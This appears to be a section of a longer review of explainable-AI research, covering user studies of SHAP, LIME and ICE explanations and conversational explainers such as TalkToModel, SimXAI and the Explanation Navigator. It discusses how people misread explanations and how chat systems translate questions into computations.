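Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether people understand more once they get answers, which neither the question bank nor dr_ant shows. The participants were 120 university students and staff, most from outside engineering and computing. They had to choose the best of three image classifiers, whose true accuracies were 84%, 72% and 57%. All three classifiers gave the same label for each of five images, so participants had to judge them by the explanations of their decisions. For instance, a good classifier might rely on a cat's head and body, and a worse one partly on the background.

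Some participants saw explanations from LIME, which, for images, marks the regions that contributed to the label. The others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, a method for neural networks that shows the important regions as a heat map. After a first attempt at the task, half of the participants discussed one more example in a text chat for as long as they liked. They believed they were chatting with an AI system, but a human expert typed the answers. The other half reread the written material about the same example for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. Then everyone did the task again.

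| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, chat | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| LIME, rereading | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM, chat | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 0.81 | 0.79 |

People with LIME explanations started out barely better than the 0.33 they would get by guessing. Chatting helped them get about three of the five images right instead of two, while rereading did almost nothing. On a seven-point scale, the people who chatted also rated their own understanding about 1.3 points higher than before with either method, and their trust in the explanations rose by about 0.8 points.

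This is good evidence that people can learn from asking questions, but weaker evidence for conversational software. A human expert answered the questions, and could recognise misunderstandings, choose examples and draw on knowledge that wasn't on the page. The people who reread had no access to that knowledge. A fairer test of conversation would have given them written answers to common questions. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately picked images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. They did not examine whether the added trust was justified, and with less reliable explanations it might not have been.

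The 60 chats contained 397 questions, which the researchers sorted into six categories:

- basic concepts of explanation methods (95)
- how the explanation method works (91)
- basic concepts of machine learning (85)
- uses, performance and limits of machine-learning models (68)
- other explanations, such as a different method or a different image (42)
- how to read the diagram (16)

Almost half of the questions were about basic concepts, such as what a deep-learning model is or what an explanation method is for. A tool could answer most of these with prepared text, without running the model. Only the 42 requests for other explanations, about one in ten questions, regularly require a new computation. Practitioners who have worked with LIME for a year would presumably ask fewer beginners' questions and more that need a computation.

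Prepared text has limits, though, because experts are bad at guessing what will confuse people. Several participants took the heat map literally and thought that the classifier measured the temperature of animals. One of them eventually asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" A designer would be unlikely to include that in a list of common questions. Others thought that LIME was part of the classifier. One participant who understood that the two were separate asked how anyone could be sure that they followed the same logic. This is a question about fidelity, which also worried the practitioners in the 2022 interviews.

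### Explanation as conversation

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a theory of why a fixed explanation leaves so much unanswered. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and argued that most AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions instead. He drew four main conclusions:

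1. Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.
2. Explanations are selective. People expect one or two causes, not all of them.
3. Causes explain better than probabilities do.
4. Explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another, and adapts it to what the other person seems to believe already.

When people ask for an explanation, they often have an unstated alternative in mind, but a SHAP chart already compares the prediction with the average of the reference population. In the loan model, an applicant who wonders why she scored higher than her self-employed neighbour needs a chart that compares her with other self-employed people. The usual chart compares her with all applicants and gives different numbers. A one-off explanation uses a comparison chosen before the user asks anything, while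 in a conversation the user can say which comparison they meant.

On the social side of explanation, Miller relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation follow maxims: they say what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the other person needs and no more, stay relevant, and are clear. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that good explanations follow the same maxims. In one experiment that supports this, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they thought the other person already knew about George's character, and about his character if they thought the person already knew the circumstances. A chart that is the same for every reader cannot adapt to what each one already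 knows.

Extra information can also do harm. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. When they also received irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme. This effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random, so people had apparently assumed that nobody would mention the facts unless they mattered. A chart with ten features may have a similar effect if only two of them matter, although the experiment did not test charts.

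People also challenge explanations. In research that Miller cites, most of the statements people made while explaining something supported a claim rather than naming a cause. He therefore asks what a system should do if the user does not accept the explanation it has selected. A one-off explanation leaves the user with nothing further to consult. The philosopher Douglas Walton designed formal dialogues for explanation, and Arioua and Croitoru later added rules for when an explanation may turn into an argument and back. Walton's dialogues can end with an examination in which the listener must answer new questions, because repeating an explanation does not prove understanding.

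Miller's case for interaction is persuasive, but most of the evidence comes from people talking to people. He applies it to software by arguing that people credit machines with human traits and will expect human explanations from them. His case also supports a good dashboard about as well as a chatbot, because "conversation" here doesn't have to mean typed sentences. Miller points out that a user can ask a question by clicking on part of a picture and get a picture in return.

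### How people question and justify judgements

To build software that explains things as people do, designers need to know how people explain things. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, examines real exchanges in detail. The first set consists of 12 medical dialogues from recorded consultations in Norway, a Swedish textbook and conversations between American anaesthetists during surgery.

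Direct requests for an explanation were rare, even though Berman had found the Norwegian dialogues by searching for the word "why". Mostly, the doctors gave a reason along with the judgement, before anyone asked. When patients did ask, one answer often led to the next question. In one consultation, a doctor wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs. The patient asked why, and learned that her blood oxygen was a bit lower than expected. She asked how high it was, and the doctor told her it was 93%, compared with an expected level of about 95%. She then asked what that meant and whether her lungs were working poorly. Her first question was about the decision to take an X-ray, but the later ones were about the explanation, so she could not have asked them before hearing it.

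Patients also reasoned from evidence to conclusion. In a dialogue from the textbook, a doctor reports good blood tests and the patient asks whether this means he is fairly healthy for his age. The question bank has no obvious place for his question, because its categories start from a prediction the user already has.

The doctors' explanations were usually incomplete arguments, giving a fact about the patient or a general rule but not both. "Your oxygen is lower than expected" omits the rule that low oxygen can indicate a lung problem, but the word "lower" helps the patient infer it. A bar that reads "oxygen saturation: 93" doesn't give this help because it doesn't show whether 93 is high or low.

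Berman's second study used an AI system. Volunteers rated ten pieces of music, and a simple statistical model estimated their personality from the ratings. They then chatted in pairs. One person saw the other's results, with charts of how each musical preference had contributed, and had to explain them. The other person saw only the chat. Only nine of the 35 chats dealt with what the predictions were based on, even though the instructions had told people to find out. In the others, people talked about what words like "openness" mean, whether they agreed with the result, or what to do next in the experiment.

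In those nine chats, the operators worked from much the same charts that a practitioner gets from an explanation tool. One recited the numbers for each feature, but others put the charts into plain language, such as "you don't prefer high-energy, loud music". Most of what they said matched the model, but they sometimes made things up. One operator linked a person's low neuroticism score to a dislike of death metal, which was not among the model's features.

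The people asking could also be mistaken. One asked why he was neurotic, but his score was below the midpoint, so the operator had to correct him before explaining anything. Software that simply ran an explanation method on his question would have confirmed the error.

Some questions had no answer in the charts. One person asked which of her ratings had made her seem disagreeable, and the operator replied with a definition of agreeableness. She then asked whether any particular answers had led to the result, and the operator admitted to seeing only the combined preferences, not the individual tracks. She replied that this made things a lot clearer. Berman concludes that a system should tell users openly when it has no answer, because that also tells them something about how the model works.

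## How people misread an explanation that cannot answer them

The volunteer in Berman's study learned from the person she was chatting with that the charts did not contain an answer to her question. Someone reading a chart alone gets no such warning. In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues reported that such readers usually work out an answer from the chart anyway, and often keep believing it after seeing a better explanation.

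### Nine interviews about one applicant

Xuan and colleagues trained a neural network on a public dataset of credit applications and presented it as a system that scores requests for a higher credit-card limit. A score of 50 was enough for approval, and an applicant called Alex had scored 31. They interviewed nine people who had all applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning.

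Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. They had two minutes to study each one, then answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they reached each answer. None of the three explanations can answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants answered a question by relying on an assumption the explanation does not support.

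| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the current value of a feature raise or lower the score? | answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach a score of 50? | 3 of 9 | answerable | answerable |

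Participants generally understood what an explanation showed directly, but made mistakes when they extended it with a plausible rule of their own. With SHAP, four of them took the sign of an attribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that because three features had counted against Alex, their values must be low and "we need to increase them". This can work in a simple model where higher values always help, but it fails in the loan model. A self-employed applicant who asks for a short loan scores 0.3, and SHAP gives each of her two features −0.1. If she changes both, becoming a salaried applicant who asks for a long loan, her score is still 0.3.

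Seven participants assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most to the original score. For the same self-employed applicant, the software might suggest asking for a long loan. This counterfactual doesn't mention employment, although SHAP gives employment and loan length equal weight.

All nine ranked features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. A steep curve means the score would change a lot if the feature changed, but the feature's current value may still have contributed little to the score. In a linear model with independent features, for example, an applicant whose on-time payment rate is exactly average gets a SHAP value of zero for that feature, however steep the curve.

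All nine also expected Alex's ICE curves to hold for other applicants, and assumed they could add the effects of several changes together. Xuan and colleagues count adding the effects as a correct use of ICE curves, although it fails when features interact.

Xuan and colleagues report that participants rarely concluded that the information was missing. Their evidence for "rarely" is incomplete, because they list an unsupported assumption for only 34 of the 63 times someone faced an unanswerable question. The interviews may also have encouraged guessing, since people tend to answer direct questions.

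Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after the software engineering term "leaky abstraction", which means a simplification that hides details its users need. A user can read from the SHAP chart which features counted against Alex without knowing how SHAP works, but to work out what Alex should change, they have to know that SHAP never tests a change. An explanation is therefore leaky only for some questions, and a user who doesn't know how the method works can't tell which ones.

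### Why a better explanation did not correct the misreading

If people misread an explanation only because it lacks the information they want, giving them that information should fix the problem. Xuan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the same nine participants.

They first put all three explanations on one screen, as a dashboard would, and repeated the four questions. Every question now had an answer somewhere on the screen, but participants often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves. When the SHAP chart appeared to give the same ranking, the participant took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another saw that Alex was at the peak of the curve for number of loans and concluded that this number had helped the score. This seemed to be confirmed by the counterfactual,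 which did not include the number of loans. A third did not understand the SHAP chart and relied on the ICE curves alone.

Participants then chose one explanation and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot used a language model to match each question to a suitable explanation method, and ordinary software ran it. The chatbot gave relevant explanations but never mentioned that the one the participant had chosen could not answer the question. One participant, who was studying Alex's SHAP chart, received a ranking of features over all applicants and found it "very confusing" that the two rankings differed. Another read about SHAP and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. A third insisted on ranking features by ICE curves because they also showed what would happen if something changed.

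These cases show that people can keep a misreading even after getting a correct answer. They don't show how often this happens, because Xuan and colleagues don't report how many participants corrected themselves. All nine had already given their answers aloud and defended them, which may have made them harder to persuade. Someone who starts with a dashboard might use it better.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

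Research on teaching offers a possible solution. Students often keep a misconception after they hear the correct account, unless someone points out the conflict between the two. A "refutation text" therefore states the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and supplies the correct alternative. Xuan and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of models in a chatbot they call the Explanation Navigator. Its users begin with one explanation on the screen and type questions about it. For each question, the system goes through up to four steps:

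1. **Detect the need.** A language model identifies what the user wants to know.
2. **Check the scope.** The language model compares this need with a stored description of the explanation on the screen, which covers its purpose, how the software computes it and what nobody can conclude from it.
3. **Disclose the mismatch.** If the explanation cannot answer the question, the system says so and gives the reason in everyday language.
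4. **Supply another explanation.** The system runs a method that can answer the question, and explains why this method is suitable.

Suppose a user looks at an ICE curve and asks which feature mattered most. The Navigator replies that the curve comes from varying one feature while the others stay fixed, so it shows how the score changes with that feature but not how much each feature contributed to the current score. It then adds a SHAP chart and keeps the ICE curve on the screen so the user can compare them. If the original explanation can answer the question, the Navigator answers directly without adding another chart.

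The Navigator tells users only about the limit that matters for their question, so they do not have to work out which of a full list of assumptions applies. But people must write down each method's limits in advance, and Xuan and colleagues included the misreadings they had seen in the interviews. The language model must also interpret the question correctly. When the team checked a random sample of 100 questions from their later test, the system had chosen the right tool for 83. When it chooses the wrong one, the user may get a confidently worded account of an unsuitable explanation.

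### The test with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half saw SHAP attributions and the others saw ICE curves. Each half was divided into three groups. The first received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second could also question a chatbot that carried out only the Navigator's first three steps, so it could point out a mismatch but not supply another explanation. The third used the full Navigator.

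Everyone practised on two applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then all participants answered five questions about each of two new applicants, without the chatbot and with only the original type of explanation. For each applicant, four questions were close to those from the interviews, and the fifth asked whether a pattern held for all applicants. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "Cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question.

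| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Explanation only | With disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Most questions had three or four options, so people who picked at random would have recognised roughly a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Those who had only a SHAP chart did about that well, and those who had only ICE curves did worse. They evidently had reasons for their wrong answers. The pressure of an interview can't explain this result either, because these participants could tick a box to say that they couldn't tell.

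With SHAP, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full Navigator. This suggests that people had not merely learned from the chatbot to tick that box more often, which would have made them get more of these questions wrong. The chatbot groups did have other advantages over the group with only an explanation, since they spent about six minutes longer on the study and their instructions encouraged them to explore what the explanation could and could not show. The two chatbot groups are easier to compare because they had the same instructions and took about the same time. The full Navigator outperformed disclosure alone by 16 percentage points with SHAP and 26 with ICE curves.

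The test did not include a chatbot that only supplied another explanation, because Xuan and colleagues had found in the interviews that this did not reliably correct people. The test therefore shows how much a second explanation adds to disclosure, but not the reverse. The evidence that disclosure is necessary still comes from nine people.

People who learned what a SHAP chart could not show, and got nothing else, rated the chart as less detailed than people who had seen only the chart. The rating recovered with the full Navigator, which participants also found more useful than disclosure alone.

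Participants typed or clicked on about 12 questions each, and 77.5% of these were outside the scope of the explanation on the screen. People would probably ask such questions less often without prompting, because the instructions gave examples about the limits of the explanation and the chat window suggested questions that users could click. The 77.5% also includes requests to clarify a term and general questions about the AI model, which don't necessarily involve a misreading. Xuan and colleagues used a language model to classify the questions and describe the result as exploratory.

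Even with the full Navigator, people failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also took the test right after practising, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. They all worked on the same credit task, and nobody tested the Navigator on counterfactuals or with professionals such as the doctors in the 2022 interviews.

### Data scientists misread explanations too

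Earlier studies suggest that professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. Six had charts from a model that people can read directly, and five had SHAP charts of a more complicated model. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted incomes jump at that age.

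Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong with age 38. One saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Each local chart had an axis for the size of a feature's contribution. Only 5.6% of respondents described this axis accurately, although they all had a tutorial. More than half did not understand it at all, and people often mistook it for the model's prediction. About half had unknowingly received charts with labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other respondents did, but no less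 confidence in the explanations, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. More experienced respondents read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model.

Some of these errors, such as mistaking a contribution for a prediction, are about what the chart does show rather than its scope. The data scientists did worse on this than Xuan's lay participants appeared to, but the tasks were different, and it is easier to pick out the longest bars than to define the axis they are drawn on.

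The term "feature importance" also causes confusion. Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology found in 2022 that data scientists' expectations of it often did not match the methods. The term covers two kinds of measurement, they explain in *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university magazine Cursor. An ablation method replaces a person's age with other ages and measures how much the prediction changes on average. A gradient method changes the age very slightly and measures how the prediction changes. Only the gradient method indicates what would happen if the person were a little older. Some of the data scientists expected a single number to provide both measurements.

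SHAP is closer to ablation, since it fills in missing features with other people's values. Ranking features by the slope of an ICE curve at the applicant's current value is closer to the gradient method. The nine participants who used ICE curves to rank features were therefore wrong by SHAP's definition of importance, but some of them may have been using another definition that researchers accept. Instead of only marking such an inference invalid, a tool should prompt users to specify which kind of importance they mean, or state it for them.

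The confusion has persisted among people who use SHAP in their work. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored a model with SHAP. After a tutorial, one expert was still unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. On ten questions about the model and its explanations, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, a small difference for groups of this size. The novices studied the charts closely but tended to accept them as true. The experts were more sceptical and often preferred their own analysis, but several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model.

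Better charts may help a little. One data scientist in the 2020 study complained that reading SHAP's "force plot", which squeezes all the contributions into a single bar, seemed to require calipers. In two experiments with 546 participants, force plots seemed to work worse than ordinary bar charts (Collaris, Liang and Willemsen, 2026). But SHAP's waterfall chart was no better than a bar chart, even on questions about the properties it is designed to emphasise.

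### Feeling sure without understanding

People who misread an explanation often feel that they have understood it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar effect, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people overestimate how well they understand devices such as crossbows, and lower their estimate once they have to explain how those devices work.

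Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used SHAP. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each one's predicted risk of default and colours showing how each feature contributed. They could load more requests or enter an invented one to see its prediction. Forty people took part with a researcher guiding them, and another 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, and rated it again after writing down how the model worked, after predicting its output for new cases, and after seeing how well they had done.

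| Average self-rating of understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the guided participants and 72% of the online participants had lowered the rating they had given after exploring SHAP. They had reason to, because on average they got fewer than three of the eight prediction questions right, and random guessing would have got about two right.

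The guided participants became less confident when they had to explain the model, as Rozenblit and Keil would expect. Most of the online participants lost confidence only when they saw their results, which would discourage almost anyone. SHAP also did not cause all of the overconfidence, since the online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations, and SHAP raised this by only 0.42 points.

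The participants could change an invented request and watch the prediction change, so they had more than a one-off explanation. The six who thought aloud as they worked all noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered and found it hard to tell whether an unusual case was an exception or part of a pattern. Asking "what if" gave them correct answers about single cases, but they still had to work out from those answers how the model behaved in general.

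Asking users whether an explanation is clear will not reveal such problems. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an earlier study by Xuan's group, compared four kinds of explanation. Participants read the visible content of the kinds they found easiest to understand well, but often missed the limits of those explanations. In the 2026 test, people who used the full Navigator recognised at least twice as many unanswerable questions as people who had only the explanation, but they did not rate the explanation as significantly easier or harder to understand.

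## How systems turn a typed question into an explanation

A conversational explainer is a system that answers typed questions about a model. It has to work out what the user is asking, run a computation that answers the question, and put the result into words. The Explanation Navigator also checks what the explanation already on the screen can support, but it relies on the same steps. A mistake in any of them can give the user a fluent but wrong answer.

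The best-known early system is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues built for models that classify tabular data. They describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022) and cite the 2022 interviews among their reasons for building it.

### From a question to a command

TalkToModel translates each question into a command in a small formal language. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes

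filter age greater than 35 and topk 3

The first half selects the people and the second half returns their three most important features. The language has 24 operations, including ones that select cases, change the value of a feature, compute feature attributions or counterfactuals, look for patterns in the model's errors, and define technical terms. Because users can combine operations, the language covers far more questions than a list of prepared answers could.

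1. **Adapt the language.** Before the first conversation, the software adds the dataset's feature names and categories to the language. If the data contain only age and income, no command can mention any other feature.
2. **Translate the question.** A language model turns the typed question into a command. Slack and colleagues used T5, an openly available language model, and trained it further on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. Software generated these pairs by filling feature names and values into 687 handwritten templates.
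3. **Block invalid commands.** T5 writes the command piece by piece, and at each point the software rules out any piece that the language doesn't allow there.
4. **Run the command.** Ordinary code carries it out on the model and the data.
5. **Reply.** The software inserts the results into prewritten sentences, which also state the cases and changes that the results refer to.

The language model writes no part of the reply, so it cannot introduce a made-up number. But because invalid commands are blocked, even a question that the command language cannot express is turned into a valid command. Suppose a doctor asks whether a model treats night-shift patients differently, but the hospital doesn't record working hours. No command can mention working hours, and the command language has no operation for declining a question. Unless T5 happened to produce the command for a general overview of what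 the system can do, the doctor would get a correct answer to a question she had not asked. The reply states what the software computed, which gives her the best chance of noticing the mismatch.

Slack and colleagues checked their language against 31 core questions from the XAI question bank and found a command for 30 of them. Some of these commands answer the question poorly. For "why not", the command computes feature attributions for the other outcome. When there are only two outcomes, their probabilities add up to one, so SHAP gives the same numbers with the signs reversed. The user still doesn't learn what would have led to the other outcome. To answer how far a feature can move before the prediction changes, TalkToModel generates 100 counterfactuals and reports the smallest change among them, although the search may have missed a smaller one.

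### How the system knows who "these people" are

In one published example, a user is discussing a model that predicts diabetes and asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for patients over thirty. In TalkToModel's language, this is roughly

filter age greater than 30 and important bmi

The filter keeps only patients older than 30. The code then ranks the eight features for these patients and gives BMI an average rank of 2.86, where 1 is the most important.

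The user next asks which two features are more important than BMI "for these people". T5 translates one question at a time, so it has no way of knowing who these people are. It doesn't need to know, because the language includes an operation that stands for whichever group came up last:

previous filter and topk 2

When the code reaches "previous filter", it searches the earlier commands for the condition on age and applies it again. If the earlier command also contained "previous filter", the code keeps going back until it has collected all the conditions. A question about "them" works the same way. A similar operation, "previous operation", handles questions that leave out what to compute, such as "And for people under thirty?"

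The reply lists glucose and a score for family history of diabetes as the features more important than BMI. This is correct only because the command returns the top two features and BMI ranks third. If BMI had ranked first, the same command would have wrongly included it in the list.

Looking back for the last filter or operation also fails to resolve some references. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" The user means glucose, but TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and changes its prediction to diabetes. A BMI of 105 is hardly ever seen in practice. The reply includes both values, so an attentive user could catch the mistake.

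### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

Most of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. When a question requires feature attributions, TalkToModel computes five explanations, one with SHAP and four with LIME at different kernel widths. It keeps the explanation with the highest fidelity score unless the user has asked for a particular method.

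The score is based on the idea that if an explanation has found the features the model relies on, disturbing those features should change the prediction a lot. The software adds small random noise to the top-ranked feature and records how far the prediction moves on average. It then does the same with the top two features, the top three, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the results:

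change(k) = (1/N) Σₙ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ mₖ) |

score = change(1) + change(2) + … + change(K)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for case x, and εₙ is the n-th of N = 10,000 random draws of noise. The mask mₖ is 1 for the k top-ranked features and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only the top k features receive noise. K is half the number of features, rounded down. Adding noise to a category such as employment type would be meaningless, so the software replaces the category 30% of the time with one drawn from the data. If two scores are almost equal, it chooses the explanation whose ranking is more stable when the case changes slightly.

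For the self-employed applicant with the long loan, this fidelity score doesn't distinguish between the two possible feature rankings. The loan model has two features, so K is 1 and only the top-ranked feature affects the score. The software replaces that feature 30% of the time, and half of the replacements are the same as the original value, so the feature changes 15% of the time. Each change moves the model's output by 0.4, which gives a score of 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 whichever feature comes first.

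| Explanation | Attribution of each feature | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, kernel width 0.25 | +0.40 | 0.06 |
| LIME, kernel width 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.06 |
| LIME, kernel width 0.75 | +0.17 | 0.06 |
| LIME, kernel width 1 | +0.10 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | +0.10 | 0.06 |

An explanation that gave both features −0.40 would also score 0.06. The fidelity score depends only on how an explanation ranks the features, and the tie-breaker compares rankings too, so neither can show that the sizes or signs of the attributions are right.

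The score also favours methods that define importance by how the model behaves very close to the case, because it tests them with small amounts of noise. SHAP instead compares the case with a reference population. It could therefore score lower for giving a low rank to a feature that the model reacts strongly to, even if that rank is correct for SHAP's comparison.

The selected explanation also isn't necessarily good, since it has only scored better than four others. Slack and colleagues report that the selected explanations did better than either method alone on a separate test. On the diabetes data, disturbing the half of the features that the selected explanations ranked highest moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. But the explanations had been selected in much the same way, so they were bound to do well on this test.

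Users could not judge how accurate an explanation is by seeing its score, because the meaning of a score such as 0.06 depends on how much the prediction can change.

### How well TalkToModel worked

To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, on diabetes, credit and reoffending, and paid online workers to rephrase them. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, 63.5% of the credit questions and 66.4% of the reoffending questions. When a question needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples, accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%. These figures are dated, but they show a weakness of the design, because users' own questions are more likely than standard ones to need an unfamiliar combination.

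The user study compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard for the same diabetes model. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all of whom had no experience with machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool and could respond that the answer was impossible to determine.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
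|---|---|---|
| Questions completed, health workers | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Completed questions answered correctly, health workers | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions completed, professionals | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Completed questions answered correctly, professionals | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

If uncompleted questions count as wrong, the health workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. This is a large difference, but participants only had to look up facts about the model, such as how many people it wrongly predicted to have diabetes, or whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. They didn't have to diagnose anyone or decide whether to trust a prediction.

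The questions also suited a chat because participants could type most of them almost word for word, whereas dashboard users had to find the right screen. Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for 47.4% of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard. None of the ten questions depended on an earlier answer, so the study did not test follow-up questions.

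Some of the dashboard's errors may not have been errors, because six of the ten questions were about feature importance, and the answer to such a question can depend on the method. The dashboard shows SHAP values, while TalkToModel may select LIME. Slack and colleagues describe all the questions as straightforward to answer with both tools, but do not report whether the tools ranked the features the same way.

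Most health workers (73.3%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard, but only seven of the 13 professionals said the same, despite their perfect score. One professional said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves than get an answer within seconds.

A later study found the same trouble with single patients. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared the same dashboard software with a newer chat system for a model of heart disease. They asked five participants which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five wrongly named the top feature over all patients. With the chat system, four of the five answered correctly for a similar patient. The study is tiny, partly because the researchers had to exclude half of their ten recruits, some for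 apparently using AI to fill in the questionnaire. But it suggests that typed questions help because a user who names a patient gets an explanation of that patient's prediction, without having to know that other explanations cover all patients.

### Language models that choose the tools

Newer systems don't need a special language or thousands of training examples. Current language models can read a description of a piece of software and write a correct request to run it, which is known as tool calling. For each explanation method, a developer writes a short specification of what the method does, what inputs it needs and what it returns. The language model receives these specifications along with the user's question and the conversation so far.

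Nguyen and colleagues built SimXAI in this way. It has 11 tools, one that returns the prediction and ten based on the question types in the XAI question bank. The language model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, determines whether a question needs a tool and selects one. It fills in the inputs, such as a patient's number, from the question or from earlier in the conversation, and prompts the user for any it cannot find. Ordinary code then runs the tool, and the language model writes a reply from the result.

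Suppose the self-employed loan applicant asks what would happen if she took a shorter loan. The language model calls the what-if tool with her details and the shorter loan. The tool runs the loan model and returns 0.3, so the language model only has to report this number, not calculate or guess it. Xuan and colleagues divide the work the same way in the Explanation Navigator to reduce the risk of made-up explanations.

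The chat system that Barbu and colleagues tested has 20 tools and is stricter, because its language model never receives the results. The model returns a list of tools to run and a sentence describing what it will do, and the software displays the tools' output in fixed templates, as TalkToModel does. This design is mainly meant to keep patients' records away from the outside company that runs the language model, but it also prevents the model from misquoting a result.

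In exchange, the system is less conversational. One participant observed that when asked for the single most important factor, it tended to return a ranked table instead of a direct answer. It also handles follow-up questions about results poorly, because the language model has a record of the tools it requested but not of what they returned. If a user sees a SHAP chart and asks what would happen if the top feature were lower, the model cannot identify that feature.

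To find out how much the newer design helps, Nguyen and colleagues used SimXAI in place of the parts of TalkToModel that interpret questions and write replies. They left the data, the model and the explanation methods unchanged. Thirty people without special training used both versions to answer multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, some of which were follow-ups to earlier questions.

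| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted questions answered correctly | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| All questions, with "unable to answer" counted as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages and replies per chat | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes per chat | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Since the explanations were the same, the improvement must come from interpreting questions better and replying more clearly. Participants saw the largest differences in how clearly the system communicated, how well it kept track of the conversation and how much it helped them reach their goal. Four in five preferred the new version.

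The 59.0% for the original TalkToModel is far below the 91.8% that health workers achieved with it in 2022, also on diabetes data. The follow-up questions probably explain part of this gap, because the 2022 study had none. The participants also differed, and each team was testing its own system against a competitor. At the least, the gap shows that a conversational explainer's accuracy depends heavily on what people ask it.

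The interface also influences which explanations people see. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared an assistant based on a language model with two rule-based ones. People used partial dependence plots about 14 times each with the rule-based assistants but fewer than four times with the language model. They used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if questions more often with the language model. The rule-based assistants offered their options in a fixed order, which may have led people to choose the plots.

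### When the language model writes the explanation itself

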